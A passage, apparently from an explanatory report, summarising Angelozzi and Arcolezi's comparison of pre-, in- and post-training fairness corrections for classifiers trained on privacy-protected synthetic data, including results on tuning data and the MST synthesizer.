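- A version of equalised-odds post-processing that also tries to preserve calibration gave inconsistent results.

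Angelozzi and Arcolezi compared the stages of intervention by combining performance and fairness into a single score, the distance from a perfect classifier with no gap. Changing decisions after training beat changing the data in 73% of comparisons and changing the training process in 79%. The average advantage over changing the data was 0.02, which for a classifier with 85% accuracy is equivalent to cutting a gap from 0.10 to about 0.03. Angelozzi and Arcolezi suggest that post-training methods do better because they work on the model's predictions and don't have to learn a correction from noisy data.

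However, the main experiment used a fifth of the real records, without privacy protection, to tune the methods that change decisions after training. When the researchers repeated the test with privacy-protected tuning data, reject option classification and equalised-odds post-processing still gave the best results.

The choice of synthesizer also limits what a correction can achieve. With MST, which measures only the tables linking the most strongly related pairs of features, the corrections still narrowed the gaps. But accuracy stayed well below that of corrected models trained on real data, even as the privacy guarantee was weakened to ε = 20.
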